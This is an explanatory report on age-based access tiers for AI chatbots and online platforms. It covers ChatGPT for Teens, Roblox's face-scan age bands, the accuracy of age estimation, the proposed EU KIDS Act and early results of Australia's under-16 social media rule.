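A rule that an AI agent must ask a parent before spending a 15-year-old's money works only if the service can identify which users are 15. OpenAI and Roblox, a platform where children play and build games together, both sort users by age on a very large scale. ChatGPT has one tier for ages 13 to 17 and estimates who belongs in it partly from how people use their accounts. Roblox scans faces to estimate age, and its several age tiers make it the clearest working example of staged access.

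### One tier from 13 to 17

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It automatically covers anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone whose age the company's system estimates as under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts and filters that OpenAI turns on for those accounts. It is not a separate app or model.

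The teen version of ChatGPT is stricter about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. OpenAI also tried to make it less like a companion. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may not use romantic language or terms of endearment with teenagers, and that it has stronger instructions not to suggest it has feelings. OpenAI's rules also forbid first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not explicit. OpenAI still allows minors to use open-ended chat, which Character.AI closed to them.

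ChatGPT may suggest Study Mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers, when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. Teenagers also see more frequent break reminders and a warning before they upload private images. They see no advertising, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, but eligible American teenagers can connect their Apple Health data and medical records by default. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT would also stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

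In licensing terms, this is a single five-year intermediate stage. The built-in rules are the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and they don't loosen as a user gains experience. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the protections end automatically once OpenAI identifies the account holder as an adult. Most American states also lift their last driving limits at 18, but by then a teenager has usually moved from supervised driving to driving alone.

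OpenAI's main argument for a teen version is that teenagers without a safe version would go to a less safe one, as Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Axios. Jim Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, has argued that social AI companions are unsafe for children because they are designed to create attachment. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards in the teen version keep it from acting as a companion.

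### What a linked parent can change

A parent can link their account to a teenager's if the teenager accepts the invitation. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings the parent can then change. Quiet hours block ChatGPT during one chosen period, such as 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Parents can separately control voice, image generation, saved memories and Study Mode. In ChatGPT Work, which can run code and visit websites, they can also control the browser and, separately, whether code can connect to online services. Parents can't read conversations, but they may receive an alert if there is a serious risk of self-harm or if the teenager is banned for conversations about violence.

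Most of ChatGPT's parental controls are permissive by default. Voice, images, memory, the browser and the network connection are on until a parent turns them off, and quiet hours are off until a parent sets them. Driver licensing, by contrast, restricts teenagers by default. A Tennessee teenager may not drive after 11 p.m. even if her parents have set no rule, while a 13-year-old on ChatGPT may use a browsing agent at midnight unless a linked parent has set quiet hours or turned the browser off.

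Teenagers can't change these settings while the accounts are linked, but they can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. After unlinking, the teenager stays in the teen version with its built-in protections, but the parent can no longer set quiet hours or switch features off.

The effect of the controls therefore depends on how many families link accounts and keep them linked. OpenAI's announcement of the teen version doesn't include a figure. Pew's survey suggests that fewer than four-fifths of teenage users have linked accounts. The gap between teenagers' and parents' answers implies that at least a fifth have a parent who doesn't know there is an account to link, and not every parent who does know will link to it.

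Parental controls also end, along with the other protections, if OpenAI's system wrongly identifies a linked 16-year-old as an adult. OpenAI tells the parent, but only the teenager can correct the age, and a new link needs her consent. She has little reason to do either if she prefers the adult version.

The alerts to parents did poorly in tests. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Four alerts arrived elsewhere in the tests, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to start working on a new link, which may explain some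 of the missing alerts, but Fowler also reports failures well beyond that period.

The institute had run many of the same prompts before the August launch. Where clinical reviewers thought a reply should mention a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a specific health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. There was no comparison group, so an unrelated change to the model could have caused the fall. This uncertainty matters little to a parent deciding whether to rely on the product in autumn 2026, but it makes the results weak evidence about teen tiers in general.

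During study hours set by a parent, a teenager could easily leave Study Mode by deleting a short tag that ChatGPT added to each message. In addition, 43% of the time, Study Mode offered a button to see the answer.

### Guessing age from behaviour

Any teenager can type in an adult birthdate, so OpenAI runs age prediction on accounts as a second check. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that combines account and behavioural signals. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, these include the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can change, so OpenAI may move someone to the teen version after they have used the adult version for months.

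An adult placed there by mistake can keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits or prove her age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a birthdate or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age predictions on the account. This is convenient for adults, but if a selfie check wrongly passed a 17-year-old, the behavioural check would no longer catch the mistake.

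The more dangerous of the two kinds of error leaves a minor in the adult version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The rate was especially worrying because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic chats for adults, which its advisory board unanimously opposed. The company postponed the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The 12% figure predates the August launch, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

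The other error puts adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults frustrated by the limits and worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. It gives no error rate, but ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, of whom perhaps 900 million are adults. If the system misclassified 1% of those adults, nine million people would have to choose between the teen limits and an age check. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by having the model classify more users as under 18, but it would then misclassify more adults.

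The institute's testers tried to trigger the system by sending roughly 1,000 messages over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies.

The system may still work in other cases. The accounts may have lacked signals that a real teenager's would have, such as months of use after school, and a week may be too short for the model to estimate age. OpenAI might also hesitate to act on a single statement of age, since parents sometimes share accounts with their children. But the testers stated their age repeatedly, and a prediction system that doesn't respond to that within a week leaves a teenager unprotected early on, when she is at most risk if chatbots are like cars.

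### Roblox's age bands

Roblox began requiring a face scan for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December 2025, and everywhere else in January 2026. *A New Era of Safety* (Roblox, 2026) reports that more than half of daily users in the first three countries had completed the check. Persona's software estimates the user's age from a live scan, which determines their age band. Roblox says the images are deleted immediately after processing.

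The table gives Roblox's rules for in-game chat, as set out in a letter to Ofcom. Users of every age can also chat with friends they have marked as trusted.

| Age band | Who they can chat with |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody by default; users under 13 if a parent allows it |
| 9 to 12 | Users under 16, with one-to-one messages off by default |
| 13 to 15 | Users aged 9 to 17, by text or voice |
| 16 to 17 | Users aged 13 to 24, by text or voice |
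| 18 and over | Users aged 16 and over, by text or voice |

The age bands overlap so that a 12-year-old can keep talking to a friend who turns 13. The system is meant to keep under-16s from talking to adults they don't know.

In June 2026 Roblox extended its age-based steps from chat to games, with Roblox Kids accounts for ages 5 to 8 and Roblox Select accounts for ages 9 to 15. Games for users under 16 go through extra reviews, and parents can adjust the standard chat settings until a child turns 16 (Roblox, 2026). Access to games and chat widens gradually with age, and full access from 16 requires a face scan or an identity document. Users who skip the check get a child's account without chat, based on the age they typed in, according to Tech Edition's *Roblox adds age-based Kids and Select accounts globally*.

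This default is Roblox's biggest difference from ChatGPT. A 14-year-old who enters an adult birthdate on ChatGPT gets the adult version until the prediction model classifies her as a minor. On Roblox, a false birthdate doesn't give her access to chat or the full platform because she still has to pass the age check, much as a new driver has to pass a test to get a license.

Roblox's steps depend on age alone. A 15-year-old who joined yesterday has the same limits as one who has played for five years, and users don't have to show that they can recognise an adult posing as a child before they move to a higher band.

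### Wrong ages and accounts for sale

The launch went badly. Players complained that they could no longer talk to their friends, and game developers asked Roblox to reverse the change. 9to5Mac reports that *Wired* found people on eBay advertising age-checked accounts for minors as young as nine for as little as $4. MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* reports that eBay said it was removing the listings. The article also mentions an underage player who seems to have got past the check by drawing wrinkles on their face, and a 23-year-old whom the software placed in the 16 to 17 band.

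Mistakenly placing a 23-year-old in the 16 to 17 band would let that adult talk to 13-year-olds, which the bands exist to prevent. An account already set to a nine-year-old's age also gives a predator access to children, which creates a market for such accounts. AI tiers wouldn't have the same problem where each user talks only to a chatbot, since an adult gains nothing from the 13-year-old version. The demand would come from teenagers who want adult accounts.

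CGMagazine's *Roblox Age-Verification Has Rolled Out, And It Has Problems* reports that Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, replied that it was "a fundamental misunderstanding" to suggest the technology wasn't working. He also said that early problems were to be expected. To correct errors, adults can redo the scan once or show an identity document, and parents can correct a child's age once. Roblox also looks for accounts whose pattern of play doesn't fit their age band, and may ask those users for another check. This could catch an adult on a bought account, but only after the account has been in use for some time.

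Roblox told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect of the checks, and nobody outside Roblox can yet tell whether fewer adults are contacting children. The company also argued that British law doesn't specifically require it to use highly effective age assurance, and described its measures as voluntary.

### How accurate face estimates are

Engineers usually report the accuracy of age estimation as a mean absolute error, which is the average size of the mistake in either direction. Estimating a 15-year-old's age as either 13 or 17 is a two-year error. Roblox reports a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, based on tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme in the United Kingdom.

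The American standards agency NIST runs an evaluation of age-estimation software that is open to any developer. In 2014 the best program had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that by October 2024 the lowest error was about 2.75 years on application and border photographs, averaged over 13 ages and both sexes. That is almost twice Roblox's figure. The tests used different photographs and probably different ages, so both figures could be correct. However, software with an advertised error of 1.4 years may be less accurate on a selfie taken in a dim bedroom.

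Yoti had the lowest error for ages 13 to 16 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, but other firms led on other measures. Accuracy also varies with sex and place of origin. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes a new Innovatrics program, tested in May 2026, with low errors for men from East Asia, South East Asia and Eastern Europe. Its error for East African men and women had only just fallen below 3.5 years. Region is at best a rough guide to skin tone, but a difference like this would put some groups of teenagers in the wrong tier more often than others.

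### The arithmetic of a tier boundary

If a scanner's estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the person's true age, their standard deviation is the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), which is about 1.25. A mean absolute error of 1.4 years therefore gives a standard deviation of about 1.75 years.

A girl who has just turned 15 will pass an age check set at 16 if the scan overestimates her age by at least one year. One year is 0.57 standard deviations, so if errors follow a bell curve, her chance of passing is 28%. If the service required an estimate of at least 18 to pass on the scan alone, she would need an error of three years, or 1.71 standard deviations, and her chance would fall to 4%. But this threshold would also turn away 72% of people who have just turned 17, although they are old enough. The table repeats the calculation for the larger errors in NIST's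 tests.

| Mean absolute error | Aged 15, passes a mark of 16 | Aged 15, passes a mark of 18 | Aged 17, refused at a mark of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years (Roblox's supplier) | 28% | 4% | 72% |
| 2.75 years (best in NIST's 2024 average) | 39% | 19% | 61% |
| 3.5 years (East African faces, one supplier) | 41% | 25% | 59% |

Fewer 17-year-olds fail the stricter mark with a less accurate scanner, but only because it more often overestimates their age by enough for them to pass. The same inaccuracy lets through a quarter of the 15-year-olds.

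The table's figures are for people on their birthdays. Most 15-year-olds are closer to 16 than that, so more of them pass than the table suggests. If birthdays fall evenly through the year and the mean absolute error is 1.4 years, about 39% of all 15-year-olds pass a threshold of 16 and 8% pass a threshold of 18.

The bell curve probably makes the software look more accurate than it is, because real systems make more large mistakes than the curve predicts. In a NIST test with the cutoff set at an estimated age of 25, the best program in May 2026 wrongly accepted about 1.7% of underage people. A bell curve with an error of 1.4 years predicts that fewer than one 17-year-old in 10,000 would pass. NIST's photographs and programs differ from Roblox's, but a gap this wide suggests the 4% in the table is optimistic.

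Age scans put people in the wrong tier more often when the tiers are narrow. The next table shows how many people a scan with an error of 1.4 years would put in the right tier, assuming ages are spread evenly within each tier.

| Tier | Placed correctly | Placed too high | Placed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, such as 15 only | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Two years, 16 to 17 | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Three years, 13 to 15 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
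| Five years, 13 to 17 | 72% | 14% | 14% |

On Roblox, the 22% of 13- to 15-year-olds whom the scan places too high could talk to adults up to 24 or older. Roblox's later checks should correct some of these errors, although teenagers who enjoy the extra freedom won't ask for a correction. A single tier like ChatGPT's is much easier to run, but it covers a wider range of ages, so its rules will be too strict for many 17-year-olds or too loose for many 13-year-olds.

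Any age cutoff is less effective if people can repeat the scan. If each attempt were independent, a girl who had just turned 15 would have a 63% chance of passing a cutoff of 16 at least once in three tries. The real chance is lower because software tends to misjudge the same face in the same direction, but lighting, make-up and drawn-on wrinkles can all change the result. Roblox's limit of one reset for adults is therefore sensible.

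A service can set a strict threshold for the age estimate and offer a second check to those who fall below it. Of every 1,000 people who have just turned 17, about 720 would then need an identity document, a parent's confirmation or a digital credential such as the European Union's age verification app. This still excludes 17-year-olds who have no document and whose parents won't help, and it doesn't prevent deliberate evasion, such as using an older sister's face. The extra checks are easier to justify for a feature that could cause serious harm, such as an agent that spends money, than for help with algebra.

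## The EU KIDS Act: access in three age steps

OpenAI and Roblox designed their own age tiers and can change them at any time. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed tiers that companies could not change. Its EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") would open social media to children in three steps. The Act would also regulate AI companions and chatbots, but without the age steps, a difference some news reports missed.

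### From no account to an independent one

According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Article 6 forbids social networks and video-sharing platforms to let anyone under 15 hold an independent account. Children under 13 may not have any account. The one exception is that a parent may let a child aged three or over use a video service made for young children for up to an hour a day, through the parent's own account. The service must first publish a risk assessment, and must turn off search and recommendations for the child.

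Children aged 13 and 14 can use a "mini account" created by a parent or guardian and accessed through that adult's account (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The adult approves new contacts in advance and can limit their number. Use is limited to an hour a day, which parents can shorten but not lengthen. Dreyer describes the limit as applying to each service, so a 14-year-old with mini accounts on three platforms could spend three hours a day on them.

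From 15, teenagers can open their own accounts without a parent's permission, but some protections last until 18. Their profiles are private by default, with location, camera and microphone access off, and services face restrictions on notifications during sleeping hours, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). In Germany, a parent would still have to consent to the processing of a 15-year-old's data, because the Act does not change that part of data-protection law.

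The age limit applies to a service that has any one of certain features, such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact from strangers, profiling users to recommend content or encouraging heavy use. Dreyer notes that every platform with a wide reach has at least one. A company that removed them all could presumably accept 13-year-olds, so the Act gives companies a reason to build safer services, which a plain minimum age would not. The Act does not cover messaging services, although Dreyer points out that many of the risks from contact with strangers arise there.

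### A learner stage that teenagers can skip

The mini account is much like a learner permit. A parent supervises, the one-hour cap limits exposure, and approval of contacts is roughly equivalent to a passenger limit. Ages 15 to 17 are an intermediate stage, with more freedom but some protections.

However, this learner stage is optional, whereas a Tennessee teenager must complete one before she drives alone. A European teenager whose parents never set up a mini account would get the same account at 15 as one with two years of supervised use. Some American teenagers seem to wait until 18 to avoid the driving rules, and a European teenager would have to wait at most two years to avoid supervised use. A 14-year-old who dislikes asking her mother to approve each friend may wait or give a false age, and she would then miss anything supervised use might teach.

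Nobody has tested whether it does. Once the Act was in force, researchers could compare 15-year-olds who had held mini accounts with those who had not, but families that set up the accounts probably supervise more in other ways. The Act would also apply in every member state at once, so researchers would have to rely mostly on before-and-after comparisons, as in Queensland.

### Chatbots get design rules, not steps

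Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* that the Act would "switch off AI chatbots for minors". Xinhua likewise reported that companions and chatbots would be disabled by default. On its page for children, *EU Kids Act*, the European Union says that access will depend on age group, but does not distinguish between social media and AI.

The Act itself is milder on chatbots. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the three steps are in Chapter II, which covers social networking and video-sharing. Companions and general chatbots come under Chapter III, which sets design duties to protect everyone under 18.

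The "switched off" reports probably refer to a narrower rule described in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Social networks, video platforms and games with built-in chatbots must not activate them automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and must make opting out easy. On this reading, a 12-year-old could still use a standalone chatbot app, subject to the company's minimum age.

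| Age | Social networks and video-sharing | AI companions and general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account; an hour a day on some children's video services through a parent | Design rules |
| 13 and 14 | Mini account that a parent runs, an hour a day | The same design rules |
| 15 to 17 | Independent account with protections | The same design rules |
| 18 and over | No special limits once the service has established the user's age | No special limits once the service has established the user's age |

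For AI, then, the Act has a single tier that runs from early childhood to 17. This matters because children start early and their parents often don't know. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' answers gave a figure of 26%.

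Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used AI, 14% said they confided in it. Since at least 40% of the age group used it, between about 6% and 14% of all French children that age have confided in a chatbot. This estimate is rough because, if the sample was spread evenly by age, it rests on 16 to 39 children.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires companies to avoid design features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors. Article 14 is narrower than her description. A chatbot could still comfort a lonely teenager, and a companion app could still exist, as long as its design was not likely to make her emotionally dependent.

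Roeingh's main criticism is that nobody can say where attachment turns into dependency. A chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, or claims to be irreplaceable, is an easy case. But one that is always agreeable and sympathetic can also come to feel like a friend, even if it never calls itself one. This manner can result from how a company trains the underlying model, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address.

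Companies must assess these risks before launch and monitor them afterwards. The monitoring is probably more useful, because a test lasting a few days would probably miss harm that develops slowly. Roeingh argues that the harm may come from a pattern over weeks or months in which no single message looks wrong. Zhang's survey of Character.AI users is consistent with this, since only sustained heavy use predicted lower well-being.

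The Act exempts micro and small companies from monitoring, but not from the assessment. Teenagers who leave the large services, as some Character.AI users may have done, could end up using apps from small companies that have no duty to monitor what happens to them.

Article 14 also bars chatbots, by default, from using what they learned in a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The reason given in Recital 32, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, is that memory lets a service accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. The rule would reverse ChatGPT's current default for teenagers.

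The restriction would make chatbots less useful for schoolwork, because a chatbot used as a tutor could not recall which step in algebra a pupil kept getting wrong. The safety exception makes sense, as Roeingh shows with the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. But to use it, a company would have to keep at least some of what minors write and decide which parts concern safety, so it would still accumulate sensitive records. The restriction's effect would also depend on whether a single chat that a teenager keeps going for months counts as one conversation or many.

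### Who has to prove what

AI companions can already fall under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) or data-protection law, but Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found no EU framework specific to them. The DSA requires online platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines explaining what that means. The KIDS Act would turn some of those guidelines into law.

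Under the DSA, the Commission has to prove that a platform broke the rules. In April 2026, for example, it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to assess and reduce the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. The KIDS Act would reverse the burden of proof for very large online platforms, which the DSA defines as those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They would have to show that their services are safe for children, and submit compliance plans for independent audit before introducing a relevant service or feature. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

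This part of the Act is more like approving a car model before it goes on sale than licensing a driver. The reversed burden of proof applies to very large platforms, which may not include a chatbot with its own app. Its provider would owe the same design duties, but a regulator would apparently still have to prove a breach. Because dependency is so hard to demonstrate, the burden of proof could decide many cases.

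The Act creates no new regulator. Article 34 puts social media, video and gaming platforms under the DSA's enforcement system, and companions and general chatbots under the AI Act's. If a social network built in a chatbot, the DSA's authorities would supervise the network and the AI Act's would supervise the chatbot. Galissaire warns that the same feature could fall under the DSA, the AI Act, the KIDS Act and consumer law. Article 34(7) calls on the authorities to coordinate.

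### Proving an age

Chapter V sets out when a service must verify a user's age and when weaker methods, such as age estimation, are enough. Once the Act applies, social media platforms have six months to find out which existing account holders are under 15, and must then deactivate every account whose holder's age they can't establish. They may skip the check only where they can be highly certain that the holder is old enough. The Commission's examples of such evidence are the account's opening date and a credit card on file. An old enough account is good evidence, since a 14-year-old can't have opened one 15 years ago. A credit card is weaker evidence, because it may be a parent's.

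Face scans would often misjudge age around the 15-year boundary. If their average error were 1.4 years, as Roblox reports, and the errors followed a bell curve, scans would place about 29% of 13- and 14-year-olds at 15 or over and about 22% of 15- to 17-year-olds under 15. The first error would give a child an independent account too soon. The second would mean a teenager had to go back to her parents for a mini account or show a document.

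The chatbot rules also affect adults. Galissaire explains that a service must give everyone the Chapter III protections until an age check shows they are an adult. ChatGPT now does roughly the opposite with people who give an adult birthdate. Under the Act, a 40-year-old who refused an age check would presumably get the minors' version, without memory. This is safer for teenagers who lie about their age, but it shifts much of the inconvenience to adults.

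The Commission's answer to the privacy problem is an age verification app. A user proves her age to the app once, and the app confirms to each service only that she is above the required age. The Commission says the app works without retaining identity documents or biometric data. According to Inside Privacy, a blog on data-protection law, the Commission wants at least one compliant system available in every member state by 31 December 2026. A 15-year-old without an identity document would still need another way to prove her age.

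Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the Act would put online services behind age gates, expand intrusive checks and undermine the privacy of all users. The app partly answers this objection by limiting what each service learns, but adults would still have to prove their age to use services they can now enter freely.

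Konstantin Levinzon, a co-founder of Planet VPN, raises a more practical worry about games in *The EU KIDS Act Could Put Young Gamers' Privacy at Risk* (2026). Multiplayer platforms already hold account details, voice communications, friend lists and purchases, and adding identity documents or face images would make a breach more damaging. Levinzon declares a commercial interest, since people can use software like his company's to hide their location and avoid national age rules. His argument still holds for services that collect documents or face images themselves or through a contractor, but it is much weaker for services that accept the app.

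### Where 13 and 15 came from

The lower age comes from a report on children's safety online that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen commissioned from a special panel of experts, co-chaired by Jörg Fegert and Maria Melchior. The report came out on 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), the panel recommended that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to social media or other digital services, including AI companions. It also wanted companies, rather than regulators, to carry the burden of proof. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, describes the age limit as only the headline of a 156-page report whose larger theme is safe design.

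The Commission kept the age of 13, the burden of proof and the emphasis on design, but it added a second threshold at 15 and left AI companions out of the age limits. The panel had thought of its subject as "social media plus", a category that could include companions, app stores and games, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *Broad range of digital services to face EU under-13 access curbs*. Under the panel's advice, an 11-year-old would have needed an adult to use a companion, while the proposal would let her use one with safer design on her own.

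The reason for 15 is less clear. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* argues that a single EU-wide age would replace diverging national rules and give every child similar protection, but this doesn't explain why the age should be 15. French legislators had also chosen 15, while the European Parliament had asked for 16, the age Australia uses. The choice of 15 looks more like a political compromise than a threshold based on measurement.

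A common age has one practical advantage. A French teenager could avoid a French rule by making her connection appear to come from Belgium, but to avoid an EU rule she would have to make it appear to come from outside the Union.

No evidence on chatbots settles the age either, whereas IIHS can at least point to crash rates when it recommends a licence at 17.

### The French ruling

On 14 August 2026, five weeks before the Commission published its proposal, the French Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s. According to Inside Privacy, the Council held that the ban restricted freedom of expression in a way that was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to its aim. It also held that legislators had not provided enough safeguards for private life, even though the ban would inevitably have required age checks.

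The KIDS Act uses the same age but restricts less. It bars accounts rather than access, so a 14-year-old could still watch videos on a site that needs no login. It gives 13- and 14-year-olds a supervised route, exempts non-profit encyclopaedias and educational services, and devotes a chapter to age checks. Each of these features addresses one of the French objections, but the six-month review would still affect many millions of adults.

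The French decision doesn't bind the EU. If the Act passed and someone challenged it, the EU's Court of Justice would judge it against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also protects expression and private life and requires restrictions to be proportionate. Apart from any safety benefit, staging may help the Act survive such a challenge, because a government can more easily defend giving a 14-year-old access with a parent than denying her access altogether.

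Another objection is that an age limit only postpones harm. A 15-year-old who opens her first account after two years of waiting may be as inexperienced as a 13-year-old was before the limit, and Masten's figures on 18-year-old drivers are a reason to take this seriously. The mini account is the Act's best answer, but it only works for families that use it. The objection is weaker for chatbots, because the design rules change how they behave instead of delaying their use. It applies again at 18, when the rules end all at once and a companion chatbot can start to remember users and simulate affection.

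### What Parliament and governments could change

The Act needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The European Commission is collecting comments on it, according to *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. In October 2026 Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, welcomed the proposal as a necessary step. Neither the Parliament nor the Council appears to have adopted a position by early December.

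The European Parliament's (2025) non-binding resolution on minors suggests what it may push for in the Act. In it, the Parliament described minors as more vulnerable to AI companions and chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing. If members wrote the resolution's age limits for companions into the Act, companions would have three age steps of their own, with no access under 13, access with a parent's permission from 13 to 15, and access without permission from 16.

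Such an amendment would make definitions matter far more. Roeingh notes that the Act's line between companions and general chatbots is hard to predict but has little legal effect, because both face the same duties. If companions had a minimum age, every company would want its product classed as a general chatbot. A chatbot that remembers nothing and declines to role-play might qualify for 13-year-olds, while one with a persistent character might not. Estimates of how many teenagers use companions depend heavily on the definition, so the wording legislators chose would determine how many children were restricted.

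## Australia and China: how far age limits hold in practice

The European Union's age steps are still a proposal, but Australia and China already enforce age limits online. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and since 2019, China has restricted when under-18s may play online games. Neither country wrote these limits for chatbots, but they are the largest tests so far of whether online services keep out the young people the law excludes, which a staged system for AI would depend on.

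### Who has to obey the Australian rule

The Australian law requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Neither children nor parents face a penalty if a child gets an account anyway. eSafety, the online safety regulator, listed ten services that it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A court could disagree with that list.

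Companies may choose their own age checks, but eSafety told them that a birthdate typed in by the user is not enough. They also have to find existing underage accounts and stop the owners from opening new ones. The rule covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. A parent can't consent for her, and she gets full access when she turns 16. In licensing terms, this is a minimum age with no learner or intermediate stage.

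A company that breaks the rule risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. According to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, to win a case the regulator has to show that the platform lacks appropriate systems and processes, not just that some children still have accounts.

### What changed in three months

eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* gave the early total, and by March 2026 the Australian Government put it at 5 million accounts removed, deactivated or restricted. But one child can hold several accounts, and these totals leave out any accounts that children opened afterwards. The government also complained that some platforms let under-16s repeat an age check until they passed.

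Surveys of children are more informative. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the first report from a two-year evaluation by the regulator and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The evaluation recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, just before the rule began. In March and April 2026 it followed up with about a quarter of the children, 803 of whom were still under 16. The table gives the main results for those 803. The last row covers only parents whose child had used social media in the previous four weeks.

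| | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

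About seven in ten children who had an account before the rule still had one three months later. Of every 13 who lost all their accounts, ten kept using the platforms without one and three stopped. But the 81.5% figure understates the rule's effect because it includes children who legally watched YouTube logged out.

Most of the children who kept an account had not needed to trick the platform. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Deliberate workarounds were less common: 12% had used make-up, someone else's ID or a similar trick, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Children could give more than one reason.

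Children reported no change in their sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. When eSafety asked how the rule had affected them, 65% reported no effect, 20% a negative effect and 12% a positive one. This is weak evidence about whether using less social media would help teenagers, since these children were using it about as often as before. Three months is also a short time for sleep or mood to change.

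The fall in parents' awareness matters more for a staged system. It appeared among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have hidden their use, and some parents may have assumed that a new law had stopped it. An age limit that children can easily pass could therefore leave parents less able to supervise a learner stage.

Every Australian child came under the rule on the same day, so the survey has no comparison group. The first round also ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in autumn, which may explain why children reported more homework and could also explain some of the extra messaging.

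### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, an independent team, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), tried to make up for the missing comparison group. They surveyed 436 teenagers before the rule and 408 of them again about three months later. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just under an age limit with people just over it, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the rule works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

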